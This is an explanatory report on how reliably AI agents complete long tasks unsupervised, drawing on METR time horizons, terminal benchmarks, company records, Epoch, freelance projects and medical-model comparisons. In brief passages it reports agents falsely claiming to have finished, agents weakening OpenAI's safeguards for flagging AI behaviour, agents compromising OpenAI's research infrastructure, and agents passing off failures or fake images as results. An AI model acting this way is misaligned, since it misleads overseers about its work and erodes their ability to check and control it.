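| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5.3 to 66 hours |

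Only the figure for Opus 4.6 includes METR's statistical correction of March 2026. GPT-5's horizon is more than an hour longer than METR's original estimate, mainly because METR changed the tasks and partly because it changed the software that runs them.

The new tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time. For models released since 2023, it was 165 days with the old suite and 131 days with the new one. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days with the new suite, compared with about seven months for the whole period since 2019.

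The enlarged suite soon became too easy. In February 2026, METR (2026) described it as "nearly saturated", meaning that few of its tasks could still distinguish the best models from one another. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Kinniment and colleagues therefore added much longer tasks, and some more open-ended ones, for the update METR published on 20 November 2026. Faisal reports the working-week horizon for models such as GPT-6 Astra and also, citing The Information, that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which amounts to about tenfold growth in a year.

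Suppose an agent has a horizon of 40 hours, a working week, and its success rate falls with task length about as quickly as it did for GPT-5 or Opus 4.6. By a rough calculation, it would have about a two in three chance of completing a 16-hour task, and an 80% horizon of between four and seven hours. Its chance of success on the real pipeline repair is probably lower, because these figures assume a task as tidy as METR's, timed with someone new to it.

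Models fell short of people on the update's open-ended tasks, which suggests the same, though the best models are improving. Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing AI evaluations, while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". METR has only a few open-ended tasks, so it is hard to predict how quickly models will improve on them. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, according to Newsroom America.

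### How far the estimates could be wrong

The most serious weakness in METR's estimates is the shortage of long tasks. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of them. The November suite has longer tasks, but most of their human times are also estimates. So the claim that models can do a week's work depends largely on researchers' estimates of how long that work would take a person.

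METR (2026) estimated in its March analysis that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Errors of this size probably make the longest horizons look too long, because tasks at the top of the range are more likely to have had their lengths overestimated. METR's analyst thought correcting for this might reduce the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

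The estimated horizons also depend on the choice of curve. Reasonable alternatives to METR's curve lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. In the analyst's tests, a logistic curve with the same slope (*β*) for every model best predicted results it hadn't been fitted to. This suggests that METR has too little data to measure reliably how quickly each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

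METR thinks task selection creates more uncertainty than any of these choices. About 15% of its tasks are public. Leaving them out reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks. On one of these, Opus 4.6 passed every attempt, while the previous model had failed every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate, which would mean the gap comes from Opus 4.6 happening to be strong on those few tasks.

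METR responds to criticism of its precision mainly by arguing that its published intervals are already very wide and that most reasonable changes to the method give results inside them. The intervals usually extend by about a factor of two in each direction, which for a manager is the difference between a model with an even chance of doing two days' work and one with an even chance of doing only one day's.

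Some corrections make the horizons longer. METR calculates human times from successful attempts only, so it may underestimate the length of tasks that many people failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all the lengths equally doesn't change the rate of growth. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

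*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions whether equal multiples of human time represent equal progress. Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks, without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizons of GPT-4's successors rose through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025. If Fithian is right, the later increases represent more progress than METR's chart suggests.

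The evidence that horizons are growing rapidly is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular model's horizon. The growth rate is useful for forecasting, but the owner of the pipeline needs to know what one model can do now.

### Three hours at a terminal

A second test, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), gave 15 general-purpose models up to three hours for each of 77 command-line tasks. The tasks range from playing chess against a very strong program to repairing a pipeline that calculates heatwaves and droughts from climate data. The paper doesn't report how long people take on these tasks, so its results can't be converted into METR's horizons.

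Each task's verifier gives a score from 0 to 1, with credit for partial progress. Li and colleagues counted a task as solved if the score was at least 0.95. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 37 of the 77 tasks, or 48.1%, and got a perfect score on 42.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, solved 41.6%, and Kimi K3, in third place, solved 22.1%. Across all the models, 16.8% of runs succeeded.

GPT-6 Astra's lead came from tasks that involved using examples to work out how an unknown program behaves, then writing a program that does the same. It solved 24 of these 30 tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 18. On the other 47 tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 13 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14.

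The results most relevant to the pipeline are mixed. GPT-6 Astra solved all five tasks in the category that includes data engineering. But the test also has 23 "audit and repair" tasks, in which the agent must find and fix the faults in a broken analysis. Twelve of these were not solved by any model, and on eight of those twelve, no model scored above 0.2. Li and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is sustained debugging and repair rather than a single missing step at the end.

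Agents often made considerable progress on tasks they didn't solve. GPT-6 Astra's average score was 0.69. On the 30 tasks about unknown programs, the models averaged 0.653 with partial credit but only 0.221 with all-or-nothing scoring. The value of this progress depends on the job. An engineer can continue a half-written program, but if an agent has reloaded the missing rows and not yet restored finance's corrections, the database may be worse off than before.

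More time helped most of the models. Li and colleagues checked progress every 30 minutes, and 42% of the solutions appeared after the first hour. GPT-6 Astra, however, found half of its solutions within 24 minutes and nearly all of them within an hour. A few runs, 65 in all, ended with a noticeably lower score than they had after 30 or 60 minutes, mostly in games and puzzles where a later move can undo earlier work.

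At list prices, GPT-6 Astra also cost far more on tasks it failed, an average of $664 compared with $101 on tasks it solved, because it kept working on the unsolved tasks and each step sent the model a longer history. Discounts for repeated text would reduce these costs, but anyone who leaves an agent running overnight would still want a spending limit.

The agents often claimed to have finished when they hadn't. Each time an agent said it was done, the harness ran the verifier, and if the work failed, the agent had to continue. GPT-6 Astra typically made its first claim after seven minutes, and it made an average of 24 claims on tasks it never solved. Across all models, 92% of claims came from runs that never passed.

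The 92% figure overstates how often a single report of success would be wrong, because one unsuccessful run can produce dozens of false claims, while a successful run ends as soon as a claim passes. But the 48.1% looks optimistic for unsupervised work, because each time the harness rejected a premature claim, the agent learned that something was still wrong. The shop chain has no verifier with the right answer for every part of the repair, so its agent might stop after seven minutes and report that the pipeline is fixed.

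### One success or several in a row

Li and colleagues scored one run for each model on each task, so their results don't show whether GPT-6 Astra would solve the same 37 tasks again. The repeat success rate, pass^*k*, measures how often an agent solves a task in all *k* attempts. If attempts are independent, it is the average of *p*^*k* over the tasks, where *p* is the agent's chance of solving each task in one attempt.

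The table compares three imaginary agents. The second is a simplified version of GPT-5 on tasks close to its horizon. It always succeeds on a third of the tasks, always fails on a third, and has an even chance on the rest. The last column shows pass@*k*, a more generous measure that counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

| Agent | One attempt | All of 3 | All of 8 | At least one of 3 |
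|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance on every task | 50% | 12.5% | 0.4% | 87.5% |
| Thirds, like GPT-5 | 50% | 37.5% | 33.5% | 62.5% |
| 90% on every task | 90% | 73% | 43% | 99.9% |

The first two agents have the same average score, but the second is far more likely to succeed repeatedly. The third would look impressive in a single successful run, but if it ran the pipeline every night, it would have only about a 4% chance of going 30 days without a failure.

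The right measure depends on what happens to failed attempts. If the agent works on copies of the database and a good verifier can pick out a correct repair, the company needs only one success, so pass@*k* is appropriate. If each attempt changes the live records, every failure counts, so pass^*k* is more informative. A harness that provides copies and a good verifier can therefore make an inconsistent model useful.

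Evaluators have to estimate pass^*k* from a limited number of attempts. Suppose an agent passes five of six attempts at a task. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six attempts, and ten of those include only successes, so the estimate for three successes in a row is 50%. Cubing five sixths gives 58%, but this method overestimates on average. Six attempts per task are too few to directly measure the chance of ten successes in a row.

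### Whether reliability keeps up with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. To test whether newer models are more reliable, they evaluated 14 models on two benchmarks using 12 measures. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

Part of the explanation may be that models can do a task sometimes before they can do it every time. When an agent goes from never completing a task to completing it half the time, its accuracy rises, but its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0 on the measure described earlier. Consistency recovers only as the agent gets close to succeeding on every attempt. A model that keeps moving on to harder tasks will therefore always have some that it completes only sometimes. This would not explain poor results on the other three properties, such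 as when an agent is confident but wrong.

METR is more optimistic. It says the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, and it expects the same at higher success rates. On this view, today's strongest models can reliably complete tasks that earlier models completed only occasionally, though they are still unreliable on the longest tasks they can manage.

The figures for individual models fit this less well. The 80% horizon was about a quarter of the 50% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, less than a fifth for GPT-5 and about a tenth for Opus 4.6. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about twelvefold and the 80% horizon less than fivefold. However, METR changed its tasks during this period, and the curve it fits to the results lowers the 80% horizon of a model that occasionally fails very easy tasks. The apparently slower growth of the 80% horizon could therefore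 be mostly a product of the method.

Neither result is much evidence about the success rates a company would probably want before leaving an agent alone with its financial records. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. By the statistical rule used for the date converter, showing 99% reliability on one kind of repair would take about 300 independent repairs without a failure. METR's entire January suite has 228 tasks, ranging in length from a few seconds to more than 20 hours.

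## How general agents do on real jobs

AI companies can partly judge how agents do on real jobs from the tasks their own staff give agents every day, since no company would run 300 pipeline repairs just to test an agent. Staff chose these tasks because they needed the work done, whether or not a program could grade it. Agents succeed at them much less often than METR's results would suggest for tasks of the same length.

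### OpenAI's researchers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report published in November, covers the tasks that the company's researchers delegate to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
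| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An earlier instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, explains how the company judged success at the time. An AI agent acting as a classifier decided whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI updated the method for the comparison between March and October.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably makes agents look better, because the work that is hardest to check tends to need judgement, where METR also found models weak. Counting only unaided successes has the opposite effect, because a researcher may interrupt an agent that would have succeeded anyway, or change their mind about what they want.

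Unaided success is still the right measure for a pipeline left alone overnight. In the data behind the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. Many of those tasks would presumably have failed without that help.

Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs models for users. The remaining 75% can include tasks that agents completed with some help, so Udinmwen's (2026) description of it as a failure rate, in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, is too strong.

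This variation makes the trend hard to interpret. Suppose agents' success rates stay fixed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on all others. If researchers go from delegating no monitoring tasks to making them 40% of what they delegate, the overall success rate rises from 25% to about 47%, even though the agents haven't improved.

EconoTimes notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, and the September report shows that they did. Agents' output grew in every category of work between January and August, notably in monitoring and technical help. But researchers were also delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would hide some of the agents' improvement. These two changes have opposite effects, and the published figures don't show which effect was larger. A changing mix of tasks seems unlikely to explain the whole rise, given how much models improved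 on fixed tests over the same months.

The figures also cover only the tasks that researchers thought worth delegating. An agent that completes 46% of those would probably complete a smaller share of all the tasks that take a researcher two to four hours.

OpenAI's researchers find agents useful despite these failure rates. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, and more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once, which is too much work for anyone to follow step by step. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. But researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop".

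In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction is important because completing a third of half-day to full-day tasks without help is a good result when someone checks the work, but a poor one when the system manages a company's accounts unsupervised.

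Success rates also leave out the damage agents do. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service it used to run training. In October, the company reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. For the owner of the pipeline, a failed repair that switches off the check for missing rows is much worse than one that leaves the tables alone.

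### Google's records

Google is also cautious about how much agents can do alone, though it has published less detailed evidence. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some parts are becoming automated, but people remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

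That leaves about 12% of changes that agents made alone, far below OpenAI's 46%, but the two companies count different things. Google's figure covers changes to production code, where a mistake can affect users, and seems to exclude any change a human contributed to. OpenAI's covers research tasks that people chose to delegate.

The Gemini 4 Argon model card also contains data on how agents perform inside Google, which Naam uses alongside OpenAI's data. His ratios imply an 80% time horizon of about nine minutes for Google's agents and about 12 minutes for OpenAI's.

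### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam thinks these short horizons show that popular forecasts are badly wrong about what AI can do. Like METR's other critics, he points out that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. He finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast. He also calculates that the task lengths in *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, are 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's.

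OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The first two rows of this table come from fitting a curve like METR's to the success rates for the two bands of task length, treating the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long. The last row uses METR's working-week result from November and its rough 80% range.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's records, March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
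| OpenAI's records, October | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| Best models on METR's tasks | about 40 hours | 4 to 7 hours |

The October estimate of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. The gap between records and benchmarks is large at both success rates; at 50%, METR's horizon is about 18 times as long as the one from OpenAI's records. The table also fits Naam's claim of slow growth at 80%, although the 50% horizon doubled about every five months. But the 80% estimates depend on extending the curve far below two hours, the shortest task in either band, so a small error in the success rates would change them a lot.

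Naam's ratio of 133 is probably much too high. He estimates that the best models available on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's, but METR's later results suggest four to seven hours. His smaller ratios match each company's records with benchmark scores for the corresponding models. They imply a benchmark horizon of a little over six hours, which is within that range, so the ratio of 33 is plausible.

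Naam lists three objections to his argument. One is that he estimated horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, instead of taking them directly from METR's tests. Errors in this conversion could explain the 26.7-hour figure but not the whole gap, because METR's own results also give horizons many times longer than the companies' records do.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam says he used little of Anthropic's data because the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The nearest equivalent is Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.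 The estimate measures a share of the work rather than a success rate, so it can't be converted into a time horizon. In two tests on real work this autumn, Anthropic's models were level with OpenAI's in one and well ahead in the other, but a lead of that size probably wouldn't close a gap of at least 18-fold.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to analyse data that nobody saved. If more than a fifth of tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent can't reach 80% success, so its 80% horizon is zero. METR's tasks, by contrast, are designed to be possible.

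If 15% of the tasks in OpenAI's October records were impossible, removing them would raise the 50% horizon in the table from 2.2 to about 3.5 hours, and the 80% horizon from 16 to about 34 minutes. The gap would shrink considerably but remain large. This correction matters less to someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone, because real jobs include impossible tasks too. If the supplier never sent one of the missing files, the chain needs an agent that stops and reports this instead of inventing the sales figures.

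Part of the gap also comes from METR timing newcomers. If newcomers take three times as long as OpenAI's staff would, METR's 40 hours equal about 13 hours of staff time, and the ratio at 50% falls from 18 to about six.

How the work is graded explains some of the rest. METR (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet work on real software issues, and its code passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time. Reviewers read a subset of the submissions and found none ready to merge. The model is old, but it is still true that code can pass its tests without being ready to merge.

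Naam is therefore right that a benchmark horizon of a week doesn't mean an agent can do a week of somebody's job. But the ratio of 33 compares different tasks, graded differently and timed with different people, so it doesn't measure how wrong METR's results are. A company would do better to start from records of similar work than to divide METR's horizon by 33.

### Work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested whether models could do its employees' work. In a pilot, *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho picked three tasks that staff had done, mostly from his own job. The models failed all three.

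Epoch later expanded the pilot into a regular test with five categories of work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Epoch graded the results against a rubric of requirements that it would also apply to a person's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task.

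The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%, but Epoch would have rejected all of their work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. An employee might have more than 35% of the work left to do, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones.

One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes would be particularly serious in unsupervised work. While running a pilot experiment on other models, it set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A similar mistake in the pipeline would be to report missing rows as a fall in sales.

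Models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even when given many examples of Epoch's graphic style, while a human designer made a simple one.

In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for an employee when working alone.

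The test covers one small organisation, and its design makes success slow to appear in the results. Before the October round, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, those left will always be ones they fail, even as agents take over more of the work.

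### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale Labs built it from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web development. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the work a paid professional delivered. An agent gets the brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

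When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, as the newsletter Import AI (2026) also reports. Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best result rose from six projects to 38 and then 99 in just over a year.

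Better harnesses probably contributed to the July result. The agents had a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a separate critic agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would. The Center for AI Safety added the critic because working agents tended to overrate their own output. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because it cost more to run.

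These projects are a good test of unsupervised work because nobody helps the agent and the evaluators judge only what the client would receive. The best agent fails nearly six projects in ten. Some failures are probably close to acceptable, but others have serious faults. In July, for example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture that was supposed to show its 3D model of a redesigned bathroom. It had made the picture with an image generator, and the model was crude and misshapen.

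The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge that opened and inspected the files. The judge had matched people's overall acceptance rate on earlier models, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted only 6.25%. People had therefore rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge accepted. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. A shop chain that relied on a similar judge to approve repairs overnight could let many bad ones through.

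Surprisingly, AI success on the freelance projects didn't fall as the projects took people longer, and if anything it rose slightly. METR's horizons are based on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. Models couldn't do some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game, but in minutes they finished some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours.

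This is consistent with METR's finding that task length predicts difficulty in software. Freelance work varies widely, so differences between fields probably matter more than differences in length. In OpenAI's records, success both fell with length and varied from 25% to 79% between types of work.

### Two unpublished research questions

An agent might do well on a published problem because the answer, or something close to it, was in its training data. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) avoided this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by using two research questions whose results had not been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both of the agents' results.

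Two questions are far too few to estimate a success rate, and models have improved since July, so the study is more useful for showing where the work failed. The agents could write the code and run the experiments, but the results didn't satisfy people who knew the subject. Epoch saw the same weakness in models that proposed promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments.

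In the pipeline, too, an agent could write the date conversion, reload the rows and recalculate three weeks of totals without a coding error, and still apply the wrong rule to finance's corrections.

### Leaving an agent alone for a day

OpenAI's October figures are the closest available guide to how a general agent would do if the shop chain left it alone for a day. They suggest about a one in three chance of success on a task that would take a person four to eight hours, and about one in five on a two-day job if the same rough curve continues. The odds might be better for the pipeline if most of the work resembles troubleshooting, which OpenAI's staff say agents do very well. In 2026, fewer researchers came to several OpenAI teams' office hours for help with experiments, and one team dropped the sessions to work on other improvements. But the chain's engineer may be less skilled at instructing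 agents than OpenAI's researchers, and a private company's old database is probably less familiar to the model than AI research code.

An agent that succeeds about one time in three can still be worth using if it works on a copy of the records. Suppose a repair would take the engineer six hours, the agent succeeds 35% of the time, and its failed attempts save no time. Each attempt then saves an average of 2.1 hours, so the chain gains time as long as checking takes less than about two hours. This assumes that the engineer catches every bad repair. If the agent works directly on the live records at the same success rate, about two in three repairs will go wrong in data that finance is already using.

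The chain should give more weight to the type of work than to its length when deciding what to delegate. An agent could reasonably watch the nightly load for a month and report problems, as long as someone has measured how many it misses. Choosing which of finance's corrections to keep might take a person only 20 minutes, but it is more like the work that agents failed to do at Epoch.

AI companies themselves often keep a person involved in the last step. The Rundown AI describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

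## General and domain-trained models compared on the same work

OpenAI's records cover only its own general-purpose agents, so they don't show whether a domain-trained model would have finished more of the same tasks. Since 2023, researchers have often tested both kinds of model on the same work, especially in medicine, and each kind has done better in some comparisons. Extra training in one field often improves a model's performance on the tasks it was trained on, but a newer or larger general model may do better still. Most of these tests end with a single answer, so they are weak evidence of how a model would perform over two days of repairs.

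### Two early wins for general models

In March 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter language model it had trained from scratch on roughly equal amounts of financial and general text. The model beat open models of similar size at financial tasks, but by the end of the year GPT-4 had outscored it on several public tests of financial text, such as judging whether a news item was positive or negative.

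That November, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested GPT-4 against models that other researchers had tuned for medicine. They used a prompting method called Medprompt, which *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* summarises, and left GPT-4's weights unchanged. For each exam question, Medprompt added worked examples of similar questions to the prompt, with reasoning that GPT-4 had written. It then ran the question several times with the answer options in a different order and combined the results. With Medprompt, GPT-4 matched or beat the medically tuned models on standard tests. *OpenMedLM* later reported that prompting could also outperform medical fine-tuning in open models.

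Neither case shows that domain training was useless. GPT-4 was almost certainly much larger than BloombergGPT, though OpenAI hasn't published its size. Medprompt also gave GPT-4 some medical preparation through worked examples from the same field as the questions. The shop chain could do something similar by putting its past pipeline repairs in the prompt.

Specialised models have also won some comparisons. In *GastroGPT*, expert raters compared a model customised for gastroenterology with GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude on ten simulated cases, without knowing which model had written each answer. GastroGPT averaged 8.1 out of 10, compared with 7.0 for Claude, 5.7 for Bard and 5.2 for GPT-4. Its scores also varied much less, which matters for unsupervised work. But the study appeared in 2025, after Google had retired the Bard name, and few doctors would still have chosen the models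 that GastroGPT beat.

### What else differs between the models

Out-of-date rivals are one of several things besides domain training that can decide a comparison:

- release date: a specialist that beats last year's general models may lose to this year's;
- size: general models usually have many more parameters, which helps them whatever their training;
- harness: one model may have better tools, search or instructions than the other;
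- cost per task: one model may use hundreds of times as much computation as the other;
- test leakage: a model may have met the questions, or even the answers, in training;
- ancestry: many specialists are general models with further training, so testing one against another company's model also compares their starting points.

MedGemma is a family of medical models that Google tuned from its general Gemma models. According to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, the most expensive model in its tests cost 500 times as much to run as the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma. Larger models often did better overall, but MedGemma beat much larger general models at interpreting medical images.

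Differences in test set-up can also distort a comparison. Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on τ²-Bench, a test of customer service, and it scored 32.5%, whereas its developer had reported 81.2%. In *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), the researchers suggest that the two teams used different versions of the test's code or ran it in different environments. Whether a domain-trained model scoring 60% outperforms Qwen would depend on which figure is used.

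In *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models on real cases from online medical communities to check for leakage of test questions into training data. They found that 84% of the models did worse on cases posted after their training data ended. Some of that drop may instead be due to medical guidelines that changed after the models were trained. Either way, scores on older public questions probably overstate how well models would do on new ones.

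These problems make a general model's win hard to interpret. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most medical models did not beat several of the general ones. The researchers warn that this isn't evidence against medical fine-tuning, because the models also differed in age, scale and overall ability.

### Medical models

A fairer test compares a specialist with the general model it came from, because the two usually share the same size and starting point. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) did this with multiple-choice questions about biomedical research articles. For each pair, the researchers counted the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, then tested whether the imbalance could be due to chance. Only one pair differed significantly. This suggests that medical tuning added little to the models' ability to assess research critically,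 though it doesn't prove that the other pairs performed equally.

The benefit of domain training seems to depend on the task. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to the 80.2% of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. It beat nearly all the general models at identifying specific disorders and did very well on factual questions. It was weaker at writing management plans (81.7%) and answering questions in sequence (87.7%), where the best general models scored about 96%. Both tasks are short, but they resemble the pipeline repair more than factual recall does, because each requires combining several pieces of information.

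Applying knowledge to a particular case is hard for both kinds of model. In Yan and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 scored highest, with only 39.2%. Baichuan M3, a medical model, scored 25.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 18.3%. Between 35% and 48% of the models' failures came from not adapting medical knowledge to the patient's circumstances. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the answers, which could have helped GPT-5.2 because models sometimes favour answers like their own. However, Yan and colleagues had two physicians check a sample of cases and found good agreement with the grader.

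For a repetitive task with fixed categories, a very small specialized model may be enough. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a classifier with 0.1 billion parameters that sorted patients' requests better than two much larger language models, one general and one medical. The comparison was uneven because the researchers trained the classifier on the hospital's own requests and gave the other models no examples. Still, it shows that learning a hospital's own rules can help a model more than broad medical knowledge. A pipeline agent might similarly benefit more from learning how its company records corrections than from general training in data engineering.

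### Two studies with opposite winners

In June 2026, two groups of researchers compared general models with OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service that many American doctors use, and reached opposite conclusions.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 practising physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. They judged questions in their own specialties, without knowing which system had written each answer. Each system's score was the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both close to zero, and GPT-5.5 scored −21. OpenEvidence also came first on usefulness, sources, completeness and ease of checking.

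GPT-5.5 may have been rated poorly partly because its answers were short. It gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. A more serious concern is that OpenEvidence collected the questions and ran the survey, although the researchers were independent of the company. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and only about 1.2% completed the evaluation. It still led in accuracy among physicians who had no account with it, but its lead fell to 14 points on questions from HealthBench, a public test.

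The other study, by Eric Oermann and colleagues at the hospital system NYU Langone, found that general models outperformed both OpenEvidence and a rival product from UpToDate. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the researchers began with 500 questions from two public tests and had three AI models judge the answers. Peer reviewers objected that the general models had trained on the answers, so the researchers added 100 questions from doctors. Three physicians from a pool of 12 rated each answer to these questions, and the general models still did better.

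OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It said the researchers had asked for access to its model to build a competing product and published the study after the company refused. Oermann stood by the results and said the team had disclosed its relevant interests. So both studies have a possible conflict of interest, in opposite directions.

The source of the questions may explain much of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues point out that the questions in the rival study came from an organisation's ChatGPT system, while theirs came from OpenEvidence. In each study, the kind of system that doctors had already chosen for the questions performed better. Adam Rodman, a physician whom Spichak interviewed, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general model for a second opinion. If other doctors do the same, both results could be correct for the questions each study used.

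Even in a fair comparison, a win for OpenEvidence wouldn't show that domain-trained weights were responsible, because the systems differ in other ways. OpenEvidence is a finished product that its developers have adapted to doctors' needs, while the general models had web search but little medical prompting. Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's lead to engineering and customisation. Neither study measured patient outcomes or tested whether a system could be trusted to act on its own answer.

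### Specialists that share a starting point

The Shanghai researchers' main experiment controls for more of these differences. They started with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a general model with 35 billion parameters, and trained separate "teachers" for fields such as search, science and tool use. They then trained a single model, Agents-A1, to combine the teachers' skills. As it trained, Agents-A1 attempted tasks from every field, and the teacher for each field scored its choices word by word. The experiment can therefore compare a specialist with a broader model of the same size and origin.

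| Test | Original model | Specialist teacher | Agents-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-level science (FrontierScience-Research) | 2.5 | 54.3 | 40.0 |
| Physics olympiads (HiPhO) | 37.0 | 46.9 | 46.4 |
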